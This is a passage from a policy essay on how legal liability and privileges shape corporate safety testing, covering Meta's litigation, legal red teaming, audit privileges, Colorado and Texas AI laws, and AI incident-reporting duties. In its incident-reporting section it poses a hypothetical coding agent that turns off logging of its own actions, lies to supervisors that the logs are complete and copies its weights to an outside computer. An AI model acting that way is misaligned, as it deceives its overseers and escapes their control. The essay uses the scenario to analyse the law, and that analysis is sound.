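The edited slides may matter more than the proposed changes to the study because, according to Williams, researchers planned to present the slides to executives. Softer wording could leave executives less aware of a danger. It could also make punitive damages harder to win in states where those damages depend on what senior managers knew. But the rulings do not establish what the executives would otherwise have learned, or that the lawyers wanted to keep it from them.

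### Has Meta cut its research?

In 2026 it became clearer how much Meta's internal records could hurt it in court. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* attributes the claimants' success in the March trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles largely to evidence of the companies' internal conduct.

On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of this depends on rival companies accepting similar obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. The District of Columbia joined the settlement, so its case will probably never establish whether Meta acted improperly on its lawyers' advice.

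Other companies could reasonably conclude that studying their users is dangerous. There are signs that Meta reached that conclusion years ago. A CNBC article quoted by Currier, a copyright blogger, says that Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents in 2021. Tech Defused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that Brian Boland, a former executive who testified in both March trials, said the teams had once worked fairly freely but no longer seemed to. Because he has left Meta, he may have limited knowledge of how they work now.

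More evidence came out in October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that newly unredacted documents describe Meta rejecting internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason. Managers may also have worried about the cost or the damage another leak would do to the company's reputation.

The clampdown followed a leak, and the large group of federal lawsuits did not begin until the next year, which suggests that publicity mattered. In August 2026, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research because the leak had shown how people could misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. This is a reason to keep research private, but it doesn't explain why a company would stop doing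 it. Still, a company that expects both leaks and lawsuits may not know which worries it more.

It is also unclear whether other companies are following Meta. The CNBC article says that after Meta's clampdown, OpenAI and Anthropic invested heavily in research on the effects of their AI models. Tech Defused says that some technology companies have cut their internal safety research teams. Neither source shows how much research changed or whether liability was the cause.

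The lawsuits may also lead to more research by outsiders. Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. Meta says it will also set up an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. But the auditor will check whether Meta is keeping its promises, which is a narrower job than looking for new kinds of harm. An expert quoted by Bansal and Hendrix expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and outside researchers may learn little from them.

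### Testing as a defence

An AI developer can use its tests to show that it took care, as OpenAI has done in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit filed in California in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide. If the tests covered the kind of harm at issue and the model passed, the company can argue that it had no reason to expect the harm.

Claimants can use a developer's own tests against it. If the tests found the problem, claimants can argue that the developer knew about it and released the model anyway. If the tests missed it, they can argue that a careful developer would have run better ones. For example, a model might refuse a single dangerous request but comply after weeks of conversation. A developer that had tested only single requests would then have to explain why it thought that was enough.

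Even a plan to test can become evidence. If OpenAI did cut its planned safety evaluation to one week, as the *Raine* complaint alleges, the family can judge OpenAI's conduct against its own plan instead of relying only on an expert's opinion. A developer could avoid this risk by planning only one week of tests from the start, but it might then struggle to convince a jury that a week was enough.

A developer that relies on its published results should expect claimants to ask for the unpublished ones. Testing is therefore a much better defence if the whole record looks good. This probably favours established tests whose results engineers can act on before release. Exploratory tests are riskier for the company because they may reveal a danger that nobody knows how to fix. Ramakrishnan worries most about these dangers because society largely relies on developers to discover them.

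Developers cannot yet know how much credit courts will give them for testing. The arguments in *Raine* are from the parties' court filings, not findings by a judge or jury. Ramakrishnan writes that courts have only recently begun to decide the first major group of injury suits about general-purpose AI models.

### Tests run by lawyers

Some law firms now offer to test AI systems. DLA Piper, a large international firm, sells "legal red teaming," in which testers look for responses that could break the law, for example on privacy or bias. In *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), the firm claims that companies in healthcare, retail and other sectors have adopted its approach. It also says that many organisations now ask how and when to do adversarial testing, rather than whether to do it.

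If that is right, legal risk is encouraging some companies to test. But DLA Piper profits from these tests, and its clients are likely to be more interested in testing than other companies are.

Its account also suggests that lawsuits are not the main obstacle. The firm says that AI is cheap to adopt but expensive to test properly, and that many companies leave testing until just before launch. Some business teams delay involving lawyers, hoping that the project will be too far along to stop by the time they do. Late testing also makes the legal problem worse, because a company that finds a serious fault a week before launch has to choose between an expensive delay and releasing a product it knows is faulty.

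Hiring a law firm may help a company claim that its test results are privileged, but the claim is far from certain to succeed. In the case described earlier, Premera had to produce its routine security audits even though its lawyers supervised them. A judge who shared Gonzalez Rogers's view of comments on research might also decide that tests meant to improve a product serve a business purpose. The claim would be even weaker for tests the law already requires. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

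Privilege also makes the tests less useful as a defence. Suppose a law firm runs ten privileged tests, and the model passes nine. The developer could show the nine good results to a jury as evidence of care, but the judge might then order it to disclose the tenth. Courts do not let a company reveal the helpful part of a privileged record and hide the rest, as Williams's order explains. The developer would have to decide whether the nine good results would help it enough in court to justify giving up the secrecy of all ten.

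A developer could try to get both benefits by running ordinary tests that it is willing to disclose and a separate set for its lawyers, much as Target did after its cyberattack. That would cost more, and engineers might not see the results they most needed.

### When the test itself may be a crime

Most of the legal risks so far come from the record of a test. For a few dangers, the test itself may be illegal. The clearest example is checking whether an AI model can produce sexual images of children.

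Developers have a strong reason to check whether their image generators can produce child sexual abuse material, because criminals can use them to make it. But in Britain it is a crime to make or possess such images, even if a computer generated them. American federal law also bans computer-generated sexual images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. A tester who asks a model for such an image and receives one may therefore have committed a serious crime, even if she only wanted to improve the safeguards.

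If the model refuses, the test produces no illegal image, although the request might still count as an attempt. If the model complies, the tester has found the fault she was looking for but now possesses illegal material. American law has a defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That might protect someone who came across an image by accident, but it fits adversarial testing poorly, because a tester may need to try hundreds of requests to learn how often the safeguards fail.

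Developers can take some safer measures. They can remove illegal images from the training data, check whether a filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, and test separately whether the model can produce pictures of children and whether it can produce adult pornography. A model that can do both may well be able to combine them. But these measures cannot fully show how the finished system would respond to a determined criminal.

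To solve this problem, someone with the power to permit the test has to do so in advance. A reporting privilege or a company's promise not to sue would not be enough, because the tester would still have broken the law. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this kind of material. Authorisation needs strict rules about who runs the tests and what happens to the images, since a broad exemption could give criminals an excuse.

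Hacking laws may similarly deter outsiders from probing a system without its owner's permission. The owner can usually solve that problem by giving permission, but no company can authorise its staff to make illegal images.

### Which tests are most at risk

Liability probably encourages companies to test for familiar dangers that they can fix before release, because skipping those tests looks careless and good results help in court. The cybersecurity interviews support this. The evidence for AI is weaker because it comes mostly from a defendant and a law firm that sells testing.

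Research into harms that are expensive to fix seems more vulnerable. Meta's slides are the best-documented example of lawyers changing how researchers presented such work, but they don't show how often this happens or whether anyone made a worse decision as a result.

There are only anecdotes about whether fear of lawsuits stops companies from doing such research at all. Better evidence would have to include the studies that companies rejected and their reasons. If those reasons came from lawyers, the companies may be able to withhold them as privileged.

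## Which legal protections for testing have been tried, and did they work?

Lawmakers and judges, mostly in the United States, have tried several ways to make it legally safer for organisations to look for their own faults. These rules cover deliberate searches, such as audits and adversarial tests, unlike the protections for pilots' and hospital reports. Some keep the results out of court, and others reduce the penalties for any faults the searches uncover.

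| Protection | What triggers it | What it protects | What the organisation must do | What claimants lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-lending privilege (1996) | A voluntary test that creates new data about discrimination | The results and any analysis of them | Correct likely violations | The results, as proof in a federal fair-lending case |
| Federal environmental audit policy (1995) | Finding a violation and promptly disclosing it | The company, from the punitive part of a fine | Correct the violation and prevent a repeat | Nothing |
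| State environmental audit laws (from 1993) | An environmental audit | The audit documents, the company's immunity from penalties, or both | Usually disclose and correct, to get immunity | The audit documents, in states with a privilege |
| Self-critical analysis privilege | A confidential internal review | The organisation's criticism of itself | Keep the review confidential | That criticism, if the judge accepts the privilege |
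| Later-repairs rule | A repair after an accident | Evidence of the repair | Make the repair | One way to prove fault |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act (never enforced) | Finding a violation, for example by red teaming | The company, from the state attorney general | Cure the violation and follow a recognised safety framework | Nothing |
| Texas's 2025 AI Act | Finding a violation, for example by red teaming | The company, from the state attorney general | Nothing further, on a literal reading | Nothing |

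### Testing lenders for discrimination

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a branch treats Black and white applicants alike. It gives a Black tester and a white tester matching invented finances and sends both to ask about a mortgage. The loan officer offers the white tester a lower rate. The bank has learned something that its loan files could not show, but it has also created evidence that it broke the law.

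In 1996, Congress created a privilege for tests that banks run to check their own compliance with fair-lending rules. Congress covered both the main fair-lending law and the Fair Housing Act, and told two agencies to write similar rules (Federal Reserve Board, 1997). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, now publishes the lending rule, *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*. Under this rule, a test qualifies only if the bank runs it voluntarily, designs it to check compliance with the main fair-lending law, and produces information that it could not get from its existing records.

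The paired testing meets those conditions, but a statistical analysis of the bank's past loans does not, even if it reveals serious discrimination, because the data already existed. By the same logic, a lender gets no privilege for checking a credit-scoring model against past applications, but probably does for testing it on invented ones.

The privilege covers the results, the drafts and the bank's conclusions. In return, the bank must act if the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred. It might retrain or discipline the loan officer and change the branch's policies. If someone challenges the privilege, a judge can read the results privately to decide whether the bank did enough.

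Earlier customers of the same loan officer lose the most. The bank must compensate a real applicant whom the test identifies as a victim, but the testers were not real applicants. The bank does not have to search its old files for people the officer mistreated, so those people may never find out.

A customer who sues can still obtain the loan files and the bank's policies, and can learn whether the bank ran a test, when and how. She cannot use the results to prove discrimination in a case under the federal lending law. If she proves discrimination another way, or the bank admits it, the court can use the results to decide what the bank owes her.

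The privilege may protect the bank less than it wants. It does not apply if she sues only under a state fair-lending law, although the bank can ask the judge to limit who sees the test results. The bank also loses the privilege if it shows the results to the public or a regulator, or uses them to defend itself.

That last condition makes it hard to tell whether the privilege works. Lenders have a reason to keep even good results secret, so outsiders cannot easily count the tests or see what lenders corrected. A convincing study would compare how often lenders tested before and after 1996, which would require their confidential records.

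### Environmental audits

Pollution law provides much better evidence, because the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept records of violations that companies disclosed. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe several well-publicised cases that made companies want protection, including one involving Coors in Colorado. In each case, a company found that a practice it had thought harmless was causing illegal emissions, told the regulator, and received a large fine for a violation that the regulator might never have found.

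Oregon passed the first state audit privilege in 1993. By August 2001, five states had only a privilege, Rhode Island had only immunity, and 20 states had both. The EPA objected that these laws kept information from the public and weakened enforcement, and it threatened to take back some states' authority to run federal pollution programmes.

The EPA chose to reduce fines for companies that disclose their own violations. Its fines have an "economic benefit" part, which recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rules, and a "gravity" part, which punishes the company. Under the policy it adopted in 1995, the EPA waives the whole gravity part if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The company must also disclose before a regulator or claimant prompts it to, and take steps to prevent a repeat. If it meets the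 other conditions but found the violation some other way, the EPA cuts the gravity part by 75%. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. In its own survey, more than 84% of the companies that responded were extremely satisfied. But these companies had chosen to disclose and had usually received a lower penalty, so their satisfaction is little evidence of whether the policy reduced pollution.

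Pfaff and Sanchirico coded 137 case files from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations that companies had disclosed, and compared them with violations that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0% of those the EPA found itself. The average fine before any discount was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 for one that the EPA handled internally and about $527,000 for one that it took to court.

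Paperwork failures still made up more than 70% of the disclosures when the researchers counted only one violation per case, which kept a few huge disclosures from dominating the result. Three cases had accounted for 1,493 of the violations, including one in which the telephone company GTE admitted that it had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

The Society of Environmental Journalists reports that the number of companies disclosing violations each year rose until 2002, fell in 2003, peaked in 2005 and then fell again for two years. In 2008 the EPA acknowledged that many disclosures were about minor paperwork and announced new measures to attract more serious ones.

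### Why companies disclosed small violations

One explanation is the structure of the fine. A company that discloses still pays the economic benefit part, while one that stays silent pays the whole fine, but only if the EPA finds the violation. If *x* is the gravity part as a share of the fine, and *p* is the chance of discovery, disclosure saves money on average when *p* is greater than 1 − *x*.

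GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the EPA waived a gravity penalty of $2.38m, about 98% of the potential fine. Disclosure therefore made financial sense if GTE thought the chance of discovery was above roughly 2%. A hypothetical factory that saved $600,000 by not replacing a filter and faced a gravity penalty of $400,000 would still pay $600,000 if it disclosed, so disclosure would make financial sense only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 60%. The policy therefore gives companies less reason to disclose the more they gained by polluting.

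Private lawsuits may have had a similar effect. The EPA can waive its own penalty, but it cannot stop a factory's neighbours from suing over emissions that the factory has admitted. A form filed late rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the duty to disclose may therefore have steered companies towards reporting paperwork failures. They could not test this, and they offer other explanations, including that record-keeping failures may be cheaper to find.

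The EPA's files also cover only what companies disclosed. If a company audited its plant, found a serious leak and repaired it without telling anyone, the environment would benefit but the case would not appear in the data. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose reducing a company's fine whenever its own audit helped the EPA to find a violation, even if the company had not come forward. This resembles the lower penalty that Arlen and Kraakman wanted for companies that police their staff, and it would remove one reason for companies to avoid auditing themselves.

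### Did companies comply better?

Studies of compliance have reached conflicting results. The economist Sarah Stafford compared compliance with hazardous waste rules before and after the EPA introduced its policy, and found no significant evidence that the policy had changed compliance. Her comparison tests the whole policy fairly directly, but a national average could easily hide a modest improvement at the few companies that took part.

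Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. They also found that regulators moved their attention away from these companies.

The second finding makes the first harder to interpret, because a company that is inspected less often will probably have fewer recorded violations even if nothing else changes. It also lends some support to another of Pfaff and Sanchirico's suggestions, that companies might confess to small violations to keep inspectors away from large ones. However, an earlier draft by Toffel and Short also found a fall in accidents that released toxic pollution, which fewer inspections would less easily explain. The improvement appeared among facilities with clean records, but they found no evidence of it among facilities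 with poor records, where regulators had most to gain.

It is unclear whether auditing itself improves compliance. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describe two earlier studies that tried to account for companies choosing whether to audit. One found better compliance with air pollution rules at facilities whose parent company, a member of the S&P 500 index, had an audit programme. The other, by the same three economists, found no significant long-term effect on hazardous waste compliance in Michigan. When they then studied air pollution in Michigan, their estimate of the effect depended on whether they accounted for how companies make decisions about audits.

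In Michigan, a company that wanted immunity for whatever an audit found had to notify the state beforehand. Researchers could therefore see which facilities planned audits, but not the results, because the state made the audit documents privileged. A similar notice requirement for other kinds of test would make it much easier to find out whether legal protection leads to more testing.

How well protection works may also depend on the threat of enforcement. In separate work, Short and Toffel found that regulators had to devote substantial resources to enforcement before companies would disclose their own violations. Other researchers found no evidence that inspections and penalties led companies to disclose. Short and Toffel's result fits the earlier worked example, in which protection made little difference to a company that expected to escape liability anyway.

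### Privileges that judges create

Congress and state legislatures wrote the protections described so far, but judges can also create privileges. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to let a dead patient's estate see the minutes of hospital staff meetings that reviewed his care. The judge thought doctors would not criticise each other candidly if a claimant's lawyer could later read their comments. Other organisations then argued that the same reasoning should protect their own internal reviews. Lawyers call this protection the self-critical analysis privilege.

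Many judges have been unconvinced that internal reviews need a legal privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured sailor wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee from before his accident. The federal appeals court for the western states said the privilege usually requires three things: a critical self-review done in confidence, a strong public interest in such reviews, and a likelihood that disclosure would discourage them. The court decided that disclosure was unlikely to discourage routine safety reviews, because companies have many other reasons to carry them out, above all to avoid lawsuits.

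This argument is persuasive when a passenger slips on a ship's deck, because the passenger can usually prove what happened without the committee's minutes. It is less persuasive when only the maker can discover a product's dangers, since the maker may then decide not to test for fear of lawsuits, as in the earlier worked example.

The privilege is also hard to rely on in practice, because a company learns whether a judge will accept it only after someone has sued, possibly years after the company decided whether to test. A lawyer advising on that decision has to assume that any future claimant will see the results. The privilege has therefore probably not encouraged much testing, even if it might help in a particular case.

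### Repairs after an accident

Judges have far more readily accepted a narrower protection, which covers repairs made after an accident. If the stairlift company replaces its switches after a rider falls, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops the rider from using the replacement to prove negligence or a defect. Without such a rule, a company might delay a repair because it would look like an admission of fault.

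The rule has several limits. The rider can still mention the new switches for other purposes, for example to contradict a company that claims no better switch was available. He can also ask about them in discovery, since the rule only affects what a jury hears. A second rider who falls after the company changes its design can use that change as evidence, because it came before his accident.

The rule also does little to protect testing. Many federal courts hold that it covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it. If a company tests its switches after an accident and then replaces them, the jury may hear about the tests but not the replacements.

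California's courts do not apply their version of the rule to strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court reasoned that a company selling thousands of the same product would not leave a fault in place just to keep evidence from one claimant, because many more claims would follow. The argument is good for a known fault, which will keep hurting people until someone repairs it. It is weaker for a fault the company only suspects, because the company can avoid creating the evidence at all.

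### AI laws that reward testing

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. It also created a defence for a company that "discovers and cures" a violation, as quoted by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. The company could discover the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review.

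The company also had to follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The software trade group BSA (2024) circulated a copy of the Act with its own proposed edits. In that copy, the company has to prove that it qualifies for the defence, which it can use only against the state's attorney general.

Suppose a developer tests a program that ranks job applicants and finds that it marks down women who have taken career breaks. If the developer corrects the program and meets the Act's other conditions, the attorney general could not penalise the developer under the Act for the period before the correction. But a woman whom the program had wrongly rejected could still sue under existing discrimination law and ask for the test results in discovery, which the Act does not prevent.

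The defence in Colorado's AI Act never protected anyone. xAI challenged the Act, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

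The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no defence for companies that test. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer and companies should need a defence less. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that legislators also removed many of the original safety and testing requirements.

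Two details of the new law may discourage companies from looking for problems. Developers must tell their business customers about a system's "known" risks and limitations, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose. Until 2030, the attorney general must also generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, but can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly. A company could therefore lose the 60 days if its own audit finds a violation and it is slow to act, but would keep them if it had never checked.

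Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, a court cannot hold a company liable if it "discovers a violation" through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing." Unlike Colorado's 2024 Act, this provision does not mention curing the violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* also describes the defence without a duty to correct what the company finds. A judge might still be reluctant to excuse a company that discovered a violation and continued it.

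The defence also fits poorly with the rest of the Act, which mainly bans building or using systems for a harmful purpose, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating illegally. Red teaming can show what a system does, but rarely why someone built it. A developer whose chatbot encourages suicide by accident has probably not broken the Act, so it does not need the defence.

A company does not have to test to get the defence, which also covers violations it learns of from someone else's complaint. Separately, the attorney general must give every company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company corrects the problem, documents the correction and changes its policies. A company that never tests can therefore wait for the notice and still avoid a penalty, unless it cannot correct the violation. Fines for violations that cannot be corrected range from $80,000 to $200,000, which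 is little for a large developer.

The Texas Act gives some help to companies that test before release, because the attorney general cannot seek a penalty over an undeployed system. But after receiving a complaint, the attorney general can demand a company's performance measures and a list of its system's known limitations. The Act also creates no privilege that would keep test results from people suing under other laws, who pose the greater threat to most developers.

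### A safe harbour for outside testers

An outside researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions will often break the developer's terms of service, even if she plans to report what she finds. The developer could close her account or sue her. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who act in good faith.

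Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue a researcher who followed its published rules for finding and disclosing flaws, and under the technical one, it would not suspend her account. Developers worry that criminals would pose as researchers, so the proposal would let trusted universities or charities decide who qualifies, or give researchers a fair way to appeal against a suspension.

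Some researchers had already lost their accounts without warning. Evidence of a wider effect is weaker because it comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the change. They said researchers delay sensitive work, share results only with friends, or study safer subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images.

This safe harbour would protect the tester from the company, but claimants could still sue the company. Suppose the researcher discovers that a chatbot encourages self-harm in long conversations and emails the developer, which has promised not to sue her. If a user later dies, his family can use her email to show that the developer knew of the danger. A developer that fears such evidence still has a reason to discourage outside tests.

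Lawmakers and officials have made limited progress since 2024. In October of that year, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI researchers from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought their difficulties came from developers' terms of service and account suspensions. In 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for the most powerful AI models, whose signatories agree not to retaliate against approved outside evaluators who follow certain rules.

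Other work has made flaws easier to report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, where a careless report could itself be a crime. The team worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to build a single form that can send a report to several developers at once. The form should help warnings reach the right people, but it does not give the sender legal protection.

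### Does protection hide too much?

The main objection to all these protections is that they favour the organisation over the people it has harmed. A privilege denies evidence to people already injured in the hope of preventing injuries to others. It may also reward companies for token tests. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite a 1996 article by Dana, who argued that audit privileges would weaken companies' reasons to prevent and correct violations.

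One reply is to protect test results only if the bank corrects the problems they reveal, as the fair-lending rule does. This helps future customers more than past ones. Someone must also check the correction, and a claimant who cannot see the results will struggle to argue that the bank did too little. The fair-lending rule partly solves this by letting the claimant know that a test took place and having a judge read the results.

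Another reply is to protect a company's analysis but not the underlying facts. This works well when the facts exist independently of the company's test. For example, a mortgage applicant can use the bank's loan files, and a factory's neighbour can sample the river. It works less well for adversarial testing, where the most important fact is often that a particular series of prompts defeats the safeguards, which nobody would know if the tester had not tried it. A claimant could run her own tests, but only if the developer still has the version that harmed her and gives her access to it. This is less of a problem for the cyberattack proposal described earlier, because an attack leaves server logs whether or not anyone investigates.

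Deadlines for correcting problems can stop a company from using legal protection to leave a known danger uncorrected. The EPA's deadlines are strict enough to do this, and they suit problems such as a leaking pipe or a missing form. They would suit an AI model less well if its developer had found a dangerous behaviour that nobody yet knew how to remove. In that case, a workable rule might require the developer to restrict the model by the deadline, even if a full correction took longer.

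The risk of token tests depends on what a company gains by testing. Under the fair-lending privilege, an easy test that finds nothing is worth little, because the bank has no damaging findings to keep confidential and loses the privilege if it publicises the result. Such a test doesn't reduce EPA fines either, because the EPA only discounts fines for violations that a company has found. A greater risk is that a company learns of a problem, expects trouble and then stages a test to "discover" it. The EPA guards against this by refusing the discount once a regulator or claimant has prompted the disclosure, but Texas's Act has no such condition.

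## How do AI laws treat a developer that reports an incident?

The Texas and Colorado laws in the previous section offered companies something in return for finding their own faults. California, New York and the European Union instead require the largest AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. Their laws mostly keep the reports from the public, but none stops an injured person from using a report in a lawsuit.

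### What a developer must report

Suppose a developer uses its newest model as a coding agent on its own servers. The model turns off the logging of its actions, reports to its supervisors that the logs are complete, and copies its weights to a computer outside the company. Nobody is hurt, and an engineer later discovers what happened.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

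Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. A death or injury counts if it results from theft of the model's weights or from the developer losing control of the model. A catastrophe also counts, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. The only kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

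The coding agent's copying of its weights therefore doesn't count by itself, because nobody was hurt. Its lie about the logs might count, but the developer would first have to decide whether the lie showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer's lawyers could argue that copying one file is far from showing a risk of 50 deaths.

New York's law uses the same definition but gives developers much less time. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. For the coding agent, the deadline would be Thursday morning at the earliest, compared with a Tuesday two weeks later in California. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The state opened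 an online portal on 10 November for large developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

The EU has two sets of rules. One, Article 73 of its AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Their providers must tell a national regulator about any serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027, so for now it applies to few systems.

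Since August 2025, EU rules have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that signed the voluntary code of practice from July 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code allows five days for serious security breaches, including a model copying its own weights, so a signatory would probably have to report the coding agent by Saturday.

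| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Little effect before December 2027 | Legal duty since August 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models |
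| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | National regulator | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Near misses | Only some deception by a model | Only some deception by a model | No | Mostly as background to a serious incident, but some security breaches count |
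| Open to public-records requests | No | No | Regulators must protect confidential information | Regulators must protect confidential information |
| Protected from use in lawsuits | No | No | No | No |
| Regulators can use it for enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact a law on frontier models that includes incident reporting.

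These laws define incidents so narrowly that they will not cover most near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed a similar pattern, a law that covered only major harm would produce less than one report for every hundred incidents that staff noticed.

Vague definitions can also let companies deny that they have anything to report. When the American road safety regulator did not make clear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied having any defects, and one later recalled its cars for the fault it had denied. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves AI developers at least as much room to argue.

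Closing loopholes in reporting laws can help. Some American states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that changed this rule.

### A confidential report can still be evidence

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. If a journalist asks California's Office of Emergency Services for a developer's report, the office can refuse. Legislators justified the exemption by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

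If the coding agent's stolen weights later helped a criminal to injure someone, the victim could sue the developer and request the report, its drafts and the engineers' messages in discovery, without needing the state's copy. Neither California nor New York created a reporting privilege. The California Legislature wrote that the duties in its law "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same words.

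The exemption still has some value to a developer because it keeps a report out of the newspapers, and a person who never hears of an incident is unlikely to sue over it. But it helps least once an injured person has sued, when the report could do the developer the most harm.

The reporting forms may make this worse. Both states require a short description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The coding agent's developer would therefore have to explain in writing why its model had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. American courts generally let a claimant use an opponent's own statements as evidence, and this explanation would be among the most useful.

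Regulators can use the reports too. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot fine anyone, but it may pass a report to other state agencies, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general where appropriate. By contrast, NASA's aviation reporting system and Denmark's compulsory one limit how authorities can punish people who file reports.

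Only the attorney general can enforce the duty to report in either state, so an injured person can't sue a developer merely for failing to report. Ordinary negligence and product liability law still apply. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators dropped safety and liability provisions from California's law after the technology industry lobbied against them.

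European regulators have duties of confidentiality, and Trout and colleagues expect much of the incident data reported under the AI Act to be available only to them. These duties do not give the developer a privilege against disclosing the data in court. European claimants have usually had less access to a company's documents than Americans, but a new EU directive on product liability narrows the gap. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case.

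Reporting can also quickly affect a European company's business. A national regulator that receives an Article 73 report has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a dangerous product off the market. Before telling the regulator, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

### Would a developer gain by staying silent?

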